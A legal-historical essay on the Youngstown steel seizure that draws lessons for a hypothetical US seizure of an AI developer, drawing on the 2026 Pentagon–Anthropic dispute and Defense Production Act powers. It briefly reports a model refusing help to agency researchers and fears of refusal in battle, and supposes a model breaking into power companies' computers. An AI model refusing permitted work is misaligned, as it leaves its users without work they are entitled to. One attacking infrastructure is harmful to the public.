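The administration had been divided over steel prices from the start. Charles Wilson, the head of defense mobilization, resigned in late March after disagreeing with Truman about the recommended raise and its effect on prices. Frank thought this split "proved fatal" because the companies followed Wilson's lead and held out. The administration split again in July. According to TIME, the companies believed that John Steelman, who had taken over Wilson's job, had promised them a $5.20 price increase, and they were close to a deal with the union when he withdrew the offer. Price chief Ellis Arnall then announced that $2.84 was the limit. Within days the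 government authorized $5.20.

The strike was partly about a price the government ended up allowing. The union shop was another obstacle, since Philip Murray was telling his members that he would accept nothing less than a full one. No one can know whether the companies would have taken $5.65 in April, but the price office had the power to offer it, and Truman would not have needed a court's approval.

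### Whether the government threw away a winnable case

Rehnquist thought the result was "contrary to what one would have expected" when the companies sued. His reasons, in the 1986 passage that Adler quotes, were that the precedents were evenly balanced, that the Court had good grounds for never reaching the constitutional question, and that Democratic presidents had appointed all nine justices.

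Other scholars' work supports this view, though they may not share it. Louis Fisher, a scholar of the separation of powers, called the decision "one of the rare occasions" on which the Court had rebuked a president's wartime act. If judges usually defer in such cases, Baldridge's answers to Judge Pine are an obvious possible explanation for why they did not in this one. Edward Corwin, a constitutional scholar, titled his 1953 article on the case "A Judicial Brick Without Straw," which suggests he thought the majority had little basis for its ruling.

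But people doubted the seizure's legality before Baldridge argued the case. Adler cites a *New York Times* report of 6 April, two days before the seizure, that Truman's top advisers doubted it had any "sound legal basis."

The justices' questions at oral argument also suggest that they were concerned with the role of Congress. Schubert cited the questions as proof of bias, and thought five justices had shown their sympathies so plainly that an observer could have forecast the result. Yet most of his examples concern the statutes. Douglas suggested that on the government's theory there was "no apparent need for Congress." Burton asked if Truman had deliberately bypassed the Taft-Hartley Act. Frankfurter said that if Perlman had permission to pick all the apples and cherries on his farm at any time, he would not need permission to pick them on a particular day, meaning that laws granting the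 President power to seize plants were pointless if he already had it. The government's lawyers would have faced the same questions even if they had never claimed unlimited power.

The justices' notes of their private conference on 16 May are even better evidence. According to the extracts Annenberg Classroom prints, Vinson opened by saying that unlimited power "is not urged here, and it could not be." Frankfurter agreed that the President had no unlimited power but still voted against the government. Black and Douglas objected that Truman had made law. Burton said the decision required a policy choice and so belonged to Congress, and Clark thought Truman could have averted the strike by using statutes. Only Jackson complained about the size of the claim. "The government does claim inherent powers here!" he said, and added that the President could throw the Constitution overboard but the Court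 could not.

These notes are fragments, and a judge may not mention everything that influences him, but the notes match the opinions the justices published two weeks later. According to an abstract by Patricia Bellia, a law professor at Notre Dame, in Legal History Blog's *Bellia on the Steel Seizure Case* (2008), the decision leaves open whether a president can ever claim an emergency power that the Constitution's text does not grant. If the government had lost because of Baldridge's theory, one would expect the justices to have agreed on rejecting it. Instead, they came closest to agreeing that Congress had not left the matter to the President.

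Baldridge's answers probably made the defeat faster and more embarrassing. They may have persuaded some justices that the Court could not avoid the case, as Justice Douglas's clerk Marshall Small believed. The argument that they changed the result is much weaker, and it can be tested by imagining each of the government's choices made differently, one at a time.

### The same seizure, with Vinson's argument

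Vinson wrote in June that the President had a duty to save Congress's defense programs until Congress could act, that he would obey whatever it decided, and that he claimed nothing more. If Baldridge had told Pine the same thing on 24 April, the argument would have had to win over two more justices to change the result, because Truman lost by six votes to three.

He would not have won Black's or Douglas's vote. Black told the conference that this was not a case of a president "tearing down the house in order to stop a fire." Douglas ruled out even a temporary seizure while Congress decided what to do, which is what Vinson was defending. Burton's vote was almost as unlikely, because he thought the Taft-Hartley Act covered the emergency and reserved seizure for Congress. Vinson's opinion does not discuss the 1947 vote that so strongly supported that reading.

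Frankfurter was a little more open to a seizure. When Douglas rejected a temporary one, he added, "I would not agree with Felix on that," so Frankfurter had apparently raised the idea. Frankfurter's published opinion leaves room for a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. But that would have required a different order from Truman, not just a better argument. Even then, Frankfurter would have had to find that Congress's 1947 vote against seizure power did not rule it out.

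Jackson is harder to predict. He told the conference that the Court should not review whether there was an emergency and that he would accept the President's word. So he agreed with Baldridge on one of the points that the press and Pine had attacked most. Vinson's theory would also have removed the claim of inherent power that annoyed Jackson. Frank thought that Jackson had assumed the most important point, that Congress had ruled out the seizure, in a single sentence. A lawyer who concentrated on that point might have made him justify it more fully. But he would probably have voted the same way, because he had an answer to the Take Care argument and was alarmed by the idea that a president could gain power over industry by sending troops abroad.

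That leaves Clark, whom better advocacy might have won, since he believed in emergency power. At the conference he spoke of two statutory methods "not involving seizure," but his opinion rested mainly on section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which does involve seizure, and he complained that the government had never explained why it did not use that section. He seems to have been more certain of his vote than of his reasons for it.

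Frank, who had helped to defend the wartime seizure of Montgomery Ward, explained a few months too late why section 18 did not fit the steel strike. Its general part covered only goods "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or the Atomic Energy Commission, and most defense steel reached the government through private manufacturers. The paragraph written for steel let the government seize a mill that refused to set aside some of its output for defense contractors, but a mill on strike has no output to set aside. If Perlman had put this to the Court, Clark might have accepted that Congress had provided no seizure procedure for this crisis, though he would still have had to decide what to make of Taft-Hartley. Even with Clark's vote, Truman would have lost five to four.

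There is also reason to doubt that Vinson's argument would have done better coming from Baldridge, because the other justices had already heard much of it from Vinson, and it persuaded only the two who joined him.

Rehnquist's other route, refusing the injunction without ruling on the seizure, had even less support. Burton told the conference that there was no reason to put off a decision, and even Vinson did not take this route in his dissent. The government might have gained time, though, if Baldridge had accepted Pine's offer of a delay in exchange for a wage freeze. A settlement before any ruling would have spared Truman the defeat. But the delay would have had to be long, because the two sides took another three months to settle, with the mills closed for most of the last two.

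### The statutes Truman passed over

If the government had relied on section 18, the constitutional question would have almost disappeared. Black and Douglas required authority from Congress, and section 18 gave it. Jackson would have put the seizure in his first category, where a president's power is greatest. Frankfurter and Burton had relied on what Congress decided in 1947, but section 18 dated from 1948, so the earlier vote could not override it. Clark had practically invited the government to use section 18.

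The argument would then have been about how much the law covered. Frank's reading allows only a small seizure because, by his account, very little steel was made exclusively for the armed forces or the Commission. Fowler's figures for February, when about 15 percent of shipments went straight to the two agencies, suggest that he understated the amount. The government would also have had to persuade the Court that a company "fails" to fill an order when its workers strike. Clark thought it did, but none of the other justices had shown much interest in the question. The Court would probably have upheld a seizure of some mills to fill military orders, but probably not a seizure of 85 companies to keep the whole industry running.

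Truman may have come to this view himself. According to Herlihy and colleagues, there were reports in July that he was considering a partial seizure under the Selective Service Act, but the strike was settled first.

Title II of the Defense Production Act would have raised even less constitutional doubt, because the government would have gone to court and offered to pay. Frank objected that the government had to put down an enormous sum at the start for property it wanted to hold for a short but unknown time. The price office's profit figures imply that the owners had about $6 billion invested in the industry, a tenth of the Defense Department's budget for 1952. Renting the mills would have cost far less than buying them, but the President did not have that much money to spend as he liked. He would have needed an appropriation from Congress, and Douglas gave a similar reason for saying that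 only Congress could authorize a seizure.

Frank also considered a seizure that came after a Taft-Hartley injunction. He thought the act was unfair to the union and offered no solution once its 80 days were over. But he wrote that several justices might have upheld a seizure if the 80 days had run out and Congress had done nothing. The opinions of Frankfurter, Burton and Clark do not rule this out. An injunction obtained in mid-April would have expired in early July, and by then the act would have required Truman to report to Congress and make recommendations.

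It is fairly clear that Congress would have refused. When Truman asked the Senate in June, with the mills closed and American troops fighting, it refused him by 15 votes. Some senators may have been punishing him for the April seizure, and an orderly request after an 80-day injunction might have done better. But if the Senate had still refused him in July, Truman would have had to seize the mills in defiance of a vote only days old, and the government's lawyers could no longer have argued that Congress was silent.

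## Lessons for a president considering the seizure of an AI developer

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using the company's AI. Anthropic is a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, one of the laws Truman chose not to use in 1952, if Amodei refused. Anthropic's Pentagon contract barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth had ordered that all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. The day after the ultimatum, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth might not need to win in court, since a credible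 threat could be enough to change the company's behavior.

Anthropic did not give way. On 3 March Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk under two statutes, which allowed the Pentagon to keep its products out of military contracts. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August a federal trial court in California struck one down and issued a permanent injunction. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

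President Trump has also talked about the government owning part of the AI companies. In June he said it might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which he described as making the public partners in a "revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). By the autumn Trump was vaguer, telling TIME "I might. Maybe I could do that" about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

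None of these steps was a seizure. As of early December 2026, nobody in the administration seems to have publicly claimed that a president has inherent power to seize an AI developer, though an unpublished internal legal opinion could exist. Hegseth at least named a statute when he made his threat, which Truman did not do when he seized the mills.

### Finding a statute that fits

Perlman conceded in 1952 that Truman had not met the conditions of any seizure statute, which left the government arguing from the weakest of Jackson's three categories of presidential power. A president's lawyers would do better to find a statute that authorizes the seizure and satisfy its conditions before the government takes possession of the company.

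The Anthropic rulings show how much can depend on which statute the government uses. Both courts had the same facts and record. The military procurement law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a defense system, and the court found that Anthropic did not fit that term. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might do so. The appeals judges therefore upheld the designation without disagreeing with the California court, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

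A president who wants to seize an AI developer has fewer statutory options than Truman had in 1952. The requisition title of the Defense Production Act let a president take property when the need was immediate, no other source of supply would do, and he had exhausted other fair means of getting its use, according to the original text on GovInfo (1950). Congress let that title lapse in the 1950s. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists three remaining titles. Title I covers compulsory orders, Title III covers loans and other financial incentives, and Title VII contains definitions and general provisions. None of them authorizes the president to take over a company.

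Title I could still do a good deal to an AI developer. The government can use it to move to the front of the queue for a product, which is routine. It can also force a company to accept a contract, and it can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Rozenshtein separates two things that Hegseth might have demanded under these broader powers:

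1. Claude as it is, without the contract's limits on use. The government would call this the same product on different terms. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government here, though not decisively.
2. A retrained Claude with its built-in restrictions removed. This looks much more like a new product, and James Baker, a former military appeals judge, has argued that Congress never clearly required companies to supply things they do not ordinarily make. Under the act's own regulations a company may normally refuse such an order. The demand would also raise the unsettled question of whether training a model is a form of speech that the First Amendment protects.

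Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president give orders to a company but leaves its owner in charge, so the company would keep its offices, staff and files.

Most of the Defense Production Act, including the power to compel contracts, also expires unless Congress renews it. The act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress did not extend it until November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). After another extension, it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved that date to 11 December, when the stopgap spending law enacted on 2 September also runs out. The extension very probably passed, because the administration was still using the act in October to subsidize gasoline and diesel production. On 3 December, the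 law firm Akin reported in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) that the White House was preparing another stopgap to 31 March, but not whether it would also extend the act.

### What is left of section 18

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which Justice Clark faulted Truman for ignoring, is still in the code as section 3816 of Title 50. It lets a president order articles that Congress has authorized "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or the Atomic Energy Commission from any company "capable of producing" them (Counsel Stack, *Utilization of industry*). If the company does not deliver, the president can take over its "plant, mine, or other facility" for a fair rental (Justia, *1994 US Code*, 1994). The special clause on steel producers also remains, with up to three years in prison for an executive who refuses to comply (FindLaw, *Utilization of industry*).

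Congress has since slowed the procedure. For an order of more than $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and then wait 60 days of continuous session, according to PolicyRisk's *Utilization of Industry*, a summary of the 2026 code. The official heading in GovInfo's *Utilization of industry* also refers to a resolution of disapproval. The president must first take advice from the National Security Resources Board, which the government abolished in 1953, so a company's lawyers could question whether he had met that requirement.

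The section suits an AI developer better than it suited the steel mills. An AI developer that objected to military uses would refuse an order outright, so the government would not have to argue that a strike counted as a failure to fill an order, as it would have in 1952. The words "capable of producing" also seem to cover a product the company could make but does not sell, which Title I does not clearly cover.

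The section's remaining terms fit an AI developer badly. Claude is a commercial product, so only a version built for the government could count as made exclusively for the armed forces, and Congress would have to have authorized buying it. The section covers "articles or materials," while access to a model over a network looks more like a service. The most serious problem is that the section lets the president seize a facility, but developers rent much of their computing power from other companies. Officials who took over a developer's own premises might find offices and very few computers. The section would not seem to let them seize the rented data center, because its owner would not have refused an order.

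If officials took control of the machines, the government and the company would argue about the model weights, the files of numbers that hold what a trained model has learned. A government lawyer could compare the weights to a factory's molds and tools, which go with the plant. The company would answer that someone who rents a factory may use the tools but may not keep a set.

Two older laws allow seizure in wartime. One applies "in time of war or when war is imminent" and lets the government take a plant whose owner refuses its orders, including orders for things the owner could make but doesn't, according to CustomsMobile's *Industrial mobilization*. The other lets the president take all or part of a factory that refuses to supply the Navy with ships or war material, as PolicyRisk shows, but only in time of war, according to the official text on GovInfo. Perlman struggled to persuade the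 justices that Korea was a war when Truman had called it a police action. A president who wanted these powers would have to call the conflict a war, or at least tell a court that war was close.

### Letting the judge review it

Baldridge told Pine that no court could review the President's finding of an emergency. The claim did not help him, and it came up again when the case reached the Supreme Court. In the Anthropic case that reached the Washington appeals court, the judges reviewed Hegseth's exclusion decision and ruled for the government. They asked only whether the decision was reasonable, and they read ambiguities in the law in the government's favor because national security was involved, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow legally required procedures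 before the exclusion as harmless error.

A president's lawyers should follow this model by submitting to review and asking the court to defer to the government on the facts. But they shouldn't expect the same deference on whether the power exists. The appeals judges were deferring to an official who was using authority Congress had given him, and Frankfurter had pointed out to Perlman in 1952 that such deference is no evidence of a power Congress hasn't granted. The government was also acting as a customer that had decided not to buy, and excluding a supplier is a much smaller step than taking its property.

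The lawyers would also need a better answer than Perlman's if a judge asked whether Congress could end the seizure. A plain yes would do the least damage. It would leave them open to the reply that Congress has already ruled the seizure out, but Perlman's wavering left him open to the same reply.

An AI developer could object, as the steel companies did not, that the president was punishing it for its opinions. The California court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about how governments should use AI. The Washington judges concluded from the same record that Hegseth had acted because the company refused a contract term. When courts can differ this much about motive, a president's own remarks become evidence, and he would be wise to make few of them. Truman called the steel companies' price demand outrageous on national radio a few hours before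 he took their mills, and he repeated the charge in letters and at news conferences.

### Proving that the country needs the company

The steel companies did not contest the government's sworn evidence in 1952 because it was obvious that an army needs steel. An AI developer would bring its own experts, who would have more grounds to dispute the government's evidence.

In the Washington case, Anthropic disputed several of Hegseth's findings. The government dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the model once it had delivered ClaudeGov, the version supplied to the government. The judges still considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also relied on Claude's refusal to help researchers at one agency with their questions and on Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that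 soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. The fear was reasonable, but it is weak evidence compared with Lovett's figures on ammunition, and it supports getting rid of Claude rather than seizing Anthropic.

To justify a seizure, officials would have to swear that the country could not do without the company, which is nearly the opposite of calling it a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein noted in February that it was hard to call Anthropic a supply chain risk and also so essential that the government must compel access to its technology. This has become harder since then, because the Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products and set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its dealings with them. Anthropic's lawyers would cite those instructions against any official who called Claude indispensable.

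Competition among AI developers also makes a seizure harder to justify. By February other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work. *United States v. Russell*, the best precedent the government had in 1952, allowed a taking only where no other source of supply was available. According to the Congressional Research Service, Title I of the Defense Production Act similarly requires the president to find that a material is scarce and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. In affidavits supporting a seizure, officials would therefore have to compare the company's model with its rivals', show what the armed forces could not do with the others, and say how soon the harm would come. The steel affidavits were weakest on this last point, as the summer strike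 showed.

### Using the statutes in order

Truman's lawyers never explained to the Court why he had not used section 18, although Frank later showed that they could have given a respectable answer. A president who wanted to seize an AI developer would need to have tried the lesser powers first, or be able to show a judge why each would fail.

The president could start with a Title I order. A company that defies one faces criminal penalties, so it would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. A judge could then rule within days on a narrow question about the order, while the company kept possession of its property. If the government won, it might not need to seize the company. If it lost because the act did not reach that far, the president could report this to Congress and ask for more authority, as the Taft-Hartley Act would have required Truman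 to do. He would have to do this early. The sixty days of notice under section 3816 is a long time in a crisis, but Truman had known about the steel dispute for more than three months, and a judge would want to know how the president had used a similar period.

It would be a mistake for the president to wait for the Defense Production Act to lapse and then argue that Congress had left him no statute to use. The wartime seizure law had lapsed before 1952, and this hurt Truman's case because Congress had then refused to replace it. Congress also let the Act's requisition title, passed in 1950, expire, and a court could easily conclude that it meant to.

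Congress may also say more about the president's powers under the act. H.R. 7688, the bill to renew the act until 2031, would allow the president to use Title I's priority orders only after a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also limit the use of the act to buy shares in companies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. Approval by one committee is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than the floor vote of 1947. But if the bill became law, a president who acted outside its terms would be in roughly Truman's position. Akin expected the Democratic majorities taking over in January to consider new restraints on the administration in the spending bills.

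### A mill can go back, but a copy stays

The government's promise to repay the steel companies was doubtful in 1952, but the government could return the mills to their owners, and it did so on 2 June.

Suppose a president takes over an AI developer without statutory authority and a judge rules against him three weeks later, as Judge Pine did with Truman. On the first day, officials copy the model weights to a government system. In the second week, they bring in a rival developer as a contractor to adapt the model for the military, and its engineers read the company's training code and its notes on which experiments failed. Then the judge orders the government to return everything.

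The officials give back the offices and the passwords. The company still has the weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place, but it is no longer the only one that has them. The government can delete its copy, but the company has no good way of checking that nobody kept another. A court order also cannot make the contractor's engineers forget what they read. The law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret, so the company cannot get that part of its property back.

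The Supreme Court considered a milder version of this problem in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data that federal law allowed the agency to disclose and to use in judging competitors' products. The Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, and that disclosing data submitted under a promise of confidentiality could be a taking. But it refused an injunction because Monsanto could sue for compensation. The Court stated this rule against injunctions for takings "duly authorized by law," and Congress had authorized what the agency did.

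Whether Congress authorized the seizure also determines what remedy the owner can seek. If it had, an AI company would probably have to accept money, even if money were a poor substitute for what it lost. Without a statute, its lawyers could argue, as the steel companies successfully did, that compensation is doubtful when nobody had the power to take the property. They could also argue that the seizure would cause harm no payment could undo. The steel companies had to assemble their evidence of such harm from affidavits about wage bargaining.

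The government could fairly reply that if officials kept their copy of the model secret and used it only for the government's own work, the company could go on selling the model to everyone else and might lose little more than a license fee. That seems right, and it would make the damages easier to calculate, but it depends on what officials do with the files in private. Section 3816 does not help either, because it provides for payment for goods and rent on a facility, and rent is a poor fit for a copy that the government keeps.

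A court would also need to act sooner than in the steel case. Judge Holtzoff refused to intervene on the first morning of the steel seizure because no harm had yet occurred, and Sawyer then held the mills for nearly two months without changing a wage. Copying a set of model weights takes hours at most, so a judge who waited to see what the government did would act too late to protect them. On the first day, the company's best request would be similar to the one U.S. Steel made to Judge Pine. It could ask the court to let the officials stay until it ruled, but forbid them to copy anything or show it to outsiders.

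The president's lawyers should offer to limit the government's use of the model before anyone asks. They could promise to run it only on the company's own machines, with the company's staff, and to log everyone who opens the files. They could also let a court-appointed expert inspect the log. Baldridge turned down a similar bargain over wages because the White House wanted to keep its threat to change them. A president who had seized the company to get a version of the model without its restrictions would also find it hard to accept such limits, because retraining the model would create a new one. Most managers and workers stayed at the steel mills under Sawyer, but no law obliges researchers to stay, and the people who knew how to retrain the model might resign.

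A promise to pay the company would not solve the legal problem either, because only Congress can make certain both the money and the company's right to sue for it. The government's lawyers might argue that the whole dispute is about the company's Pentagon contract, which would let them use the Supreme Court's recent orders sending contract claims to another court. That argument would be plausible if the government had cancelled a contract, but much less so if it had copied the company's files.

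### A sudden danger

The steel precedent is weaker against a president who seizes a company to stop its work. The surviving seizure laws are meant to obtain goods from a company that won't supply them. None of them deals with a company whose product has become dangerous and whose managers won't or can't shut it down.

Suppose engineers at an AI developer find one of its models breaking into power companies' computers, the managers refuse to turn it off, and Congress is away for the holidays. The president sends officials to take control of the servers under an order that forbids them to copy or use the model and expires in ten days unless Congress extends it. He sends the order to the leaders of both houses the same night, with sworn statements from the engineers. He would come close to meeting the conditions in Vinson's dissent, much closer than Truman did. He could also quote Clark, Burton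 and Frankfurter, who voted against Truman but did not rule out every emergency seizure without a statute.

The president's lawyers could add that Congress had been silent. Rozenshtein complains that Congress has set no substantive rules even for military AI, the area it has most reason to care about. That gap is better evidence of silence than Perlman had, because Congress had debated strikes at length before the seizure.

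The argument would still have serious weaknesses. Vinson was in the minority, and a trial judge would have to begin with Black's opinion for the Court, under which only Congress can authorize a seizure. The company would argue that the president could have asked a judge to order the model shut down, if an existing computer crime law covered what the model was doing. The case would also weaken each day that the officials stayed in place after Congress returned. The president would lose most of his advantage if he let the Pentagon start using the model, because he would then be seizing property to use it, as Truman did.

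### Shares that nobody contests

*Youngstown* reached the Supreme Court because the steel companies sued. If Benjamin Fairless of U.S. Steel and the other company presidents had accepted the seizure and the wage increase, no court would have ruled on Truman's power. The 1941 seizure of North American Aviation went unchallenged because the company accepted it.

The government can now get part of a company in much the same way. By late November 2026 it had acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A Cato analyst told CBS that the administration had done this without approval from Congress, whereas Congress had authorized the 2008 bank rescues. Most of the roughly $10 billion the government had committed by February went into Intel. In August 2025 Trump called for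 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Days later he suggested that Intel give the government a 10 percent stake, and Tan agreed. The 41 companies include U.S. Steel, which fought Sawyer in court. In 2025 the government got a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some of the company's decisions.

Trump has since said that it is "probably not too late" for a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026). The article also cites reports from July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed offering the government 5 percent of his company and suggested that other leading developers contribute as much.

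A gift of a 5 percent stake would not give the government control, and some owners may want it as a partner. But consent is hard to judge when the government regulates the company, buys from it, and has shown what it can do to a developer that refuses. Baker, writing about the Defense Production Act, observed that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result without using it. Truman's staff hoped the threat to raise wages would have the same effect, but it failed because the companies went to court.

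If a developer hands over shares under that kind of pressure, it is hard to see who would sue. The company has agreed to the deal, and to challenge it, the directors would have to tell a judge that they acted out of fear of an official who was still in office. Taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the government spends its money. Shareholders could sue the directors for giving part of the company away, but a judge could decide that suit without asking whether the president had any authority to demand it. A competitor might sue if it could show that the government was favoring the company it partly owned. Anthropic's lawsuits arose from its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, and the companies that accepted those terms had nothing to challenge.
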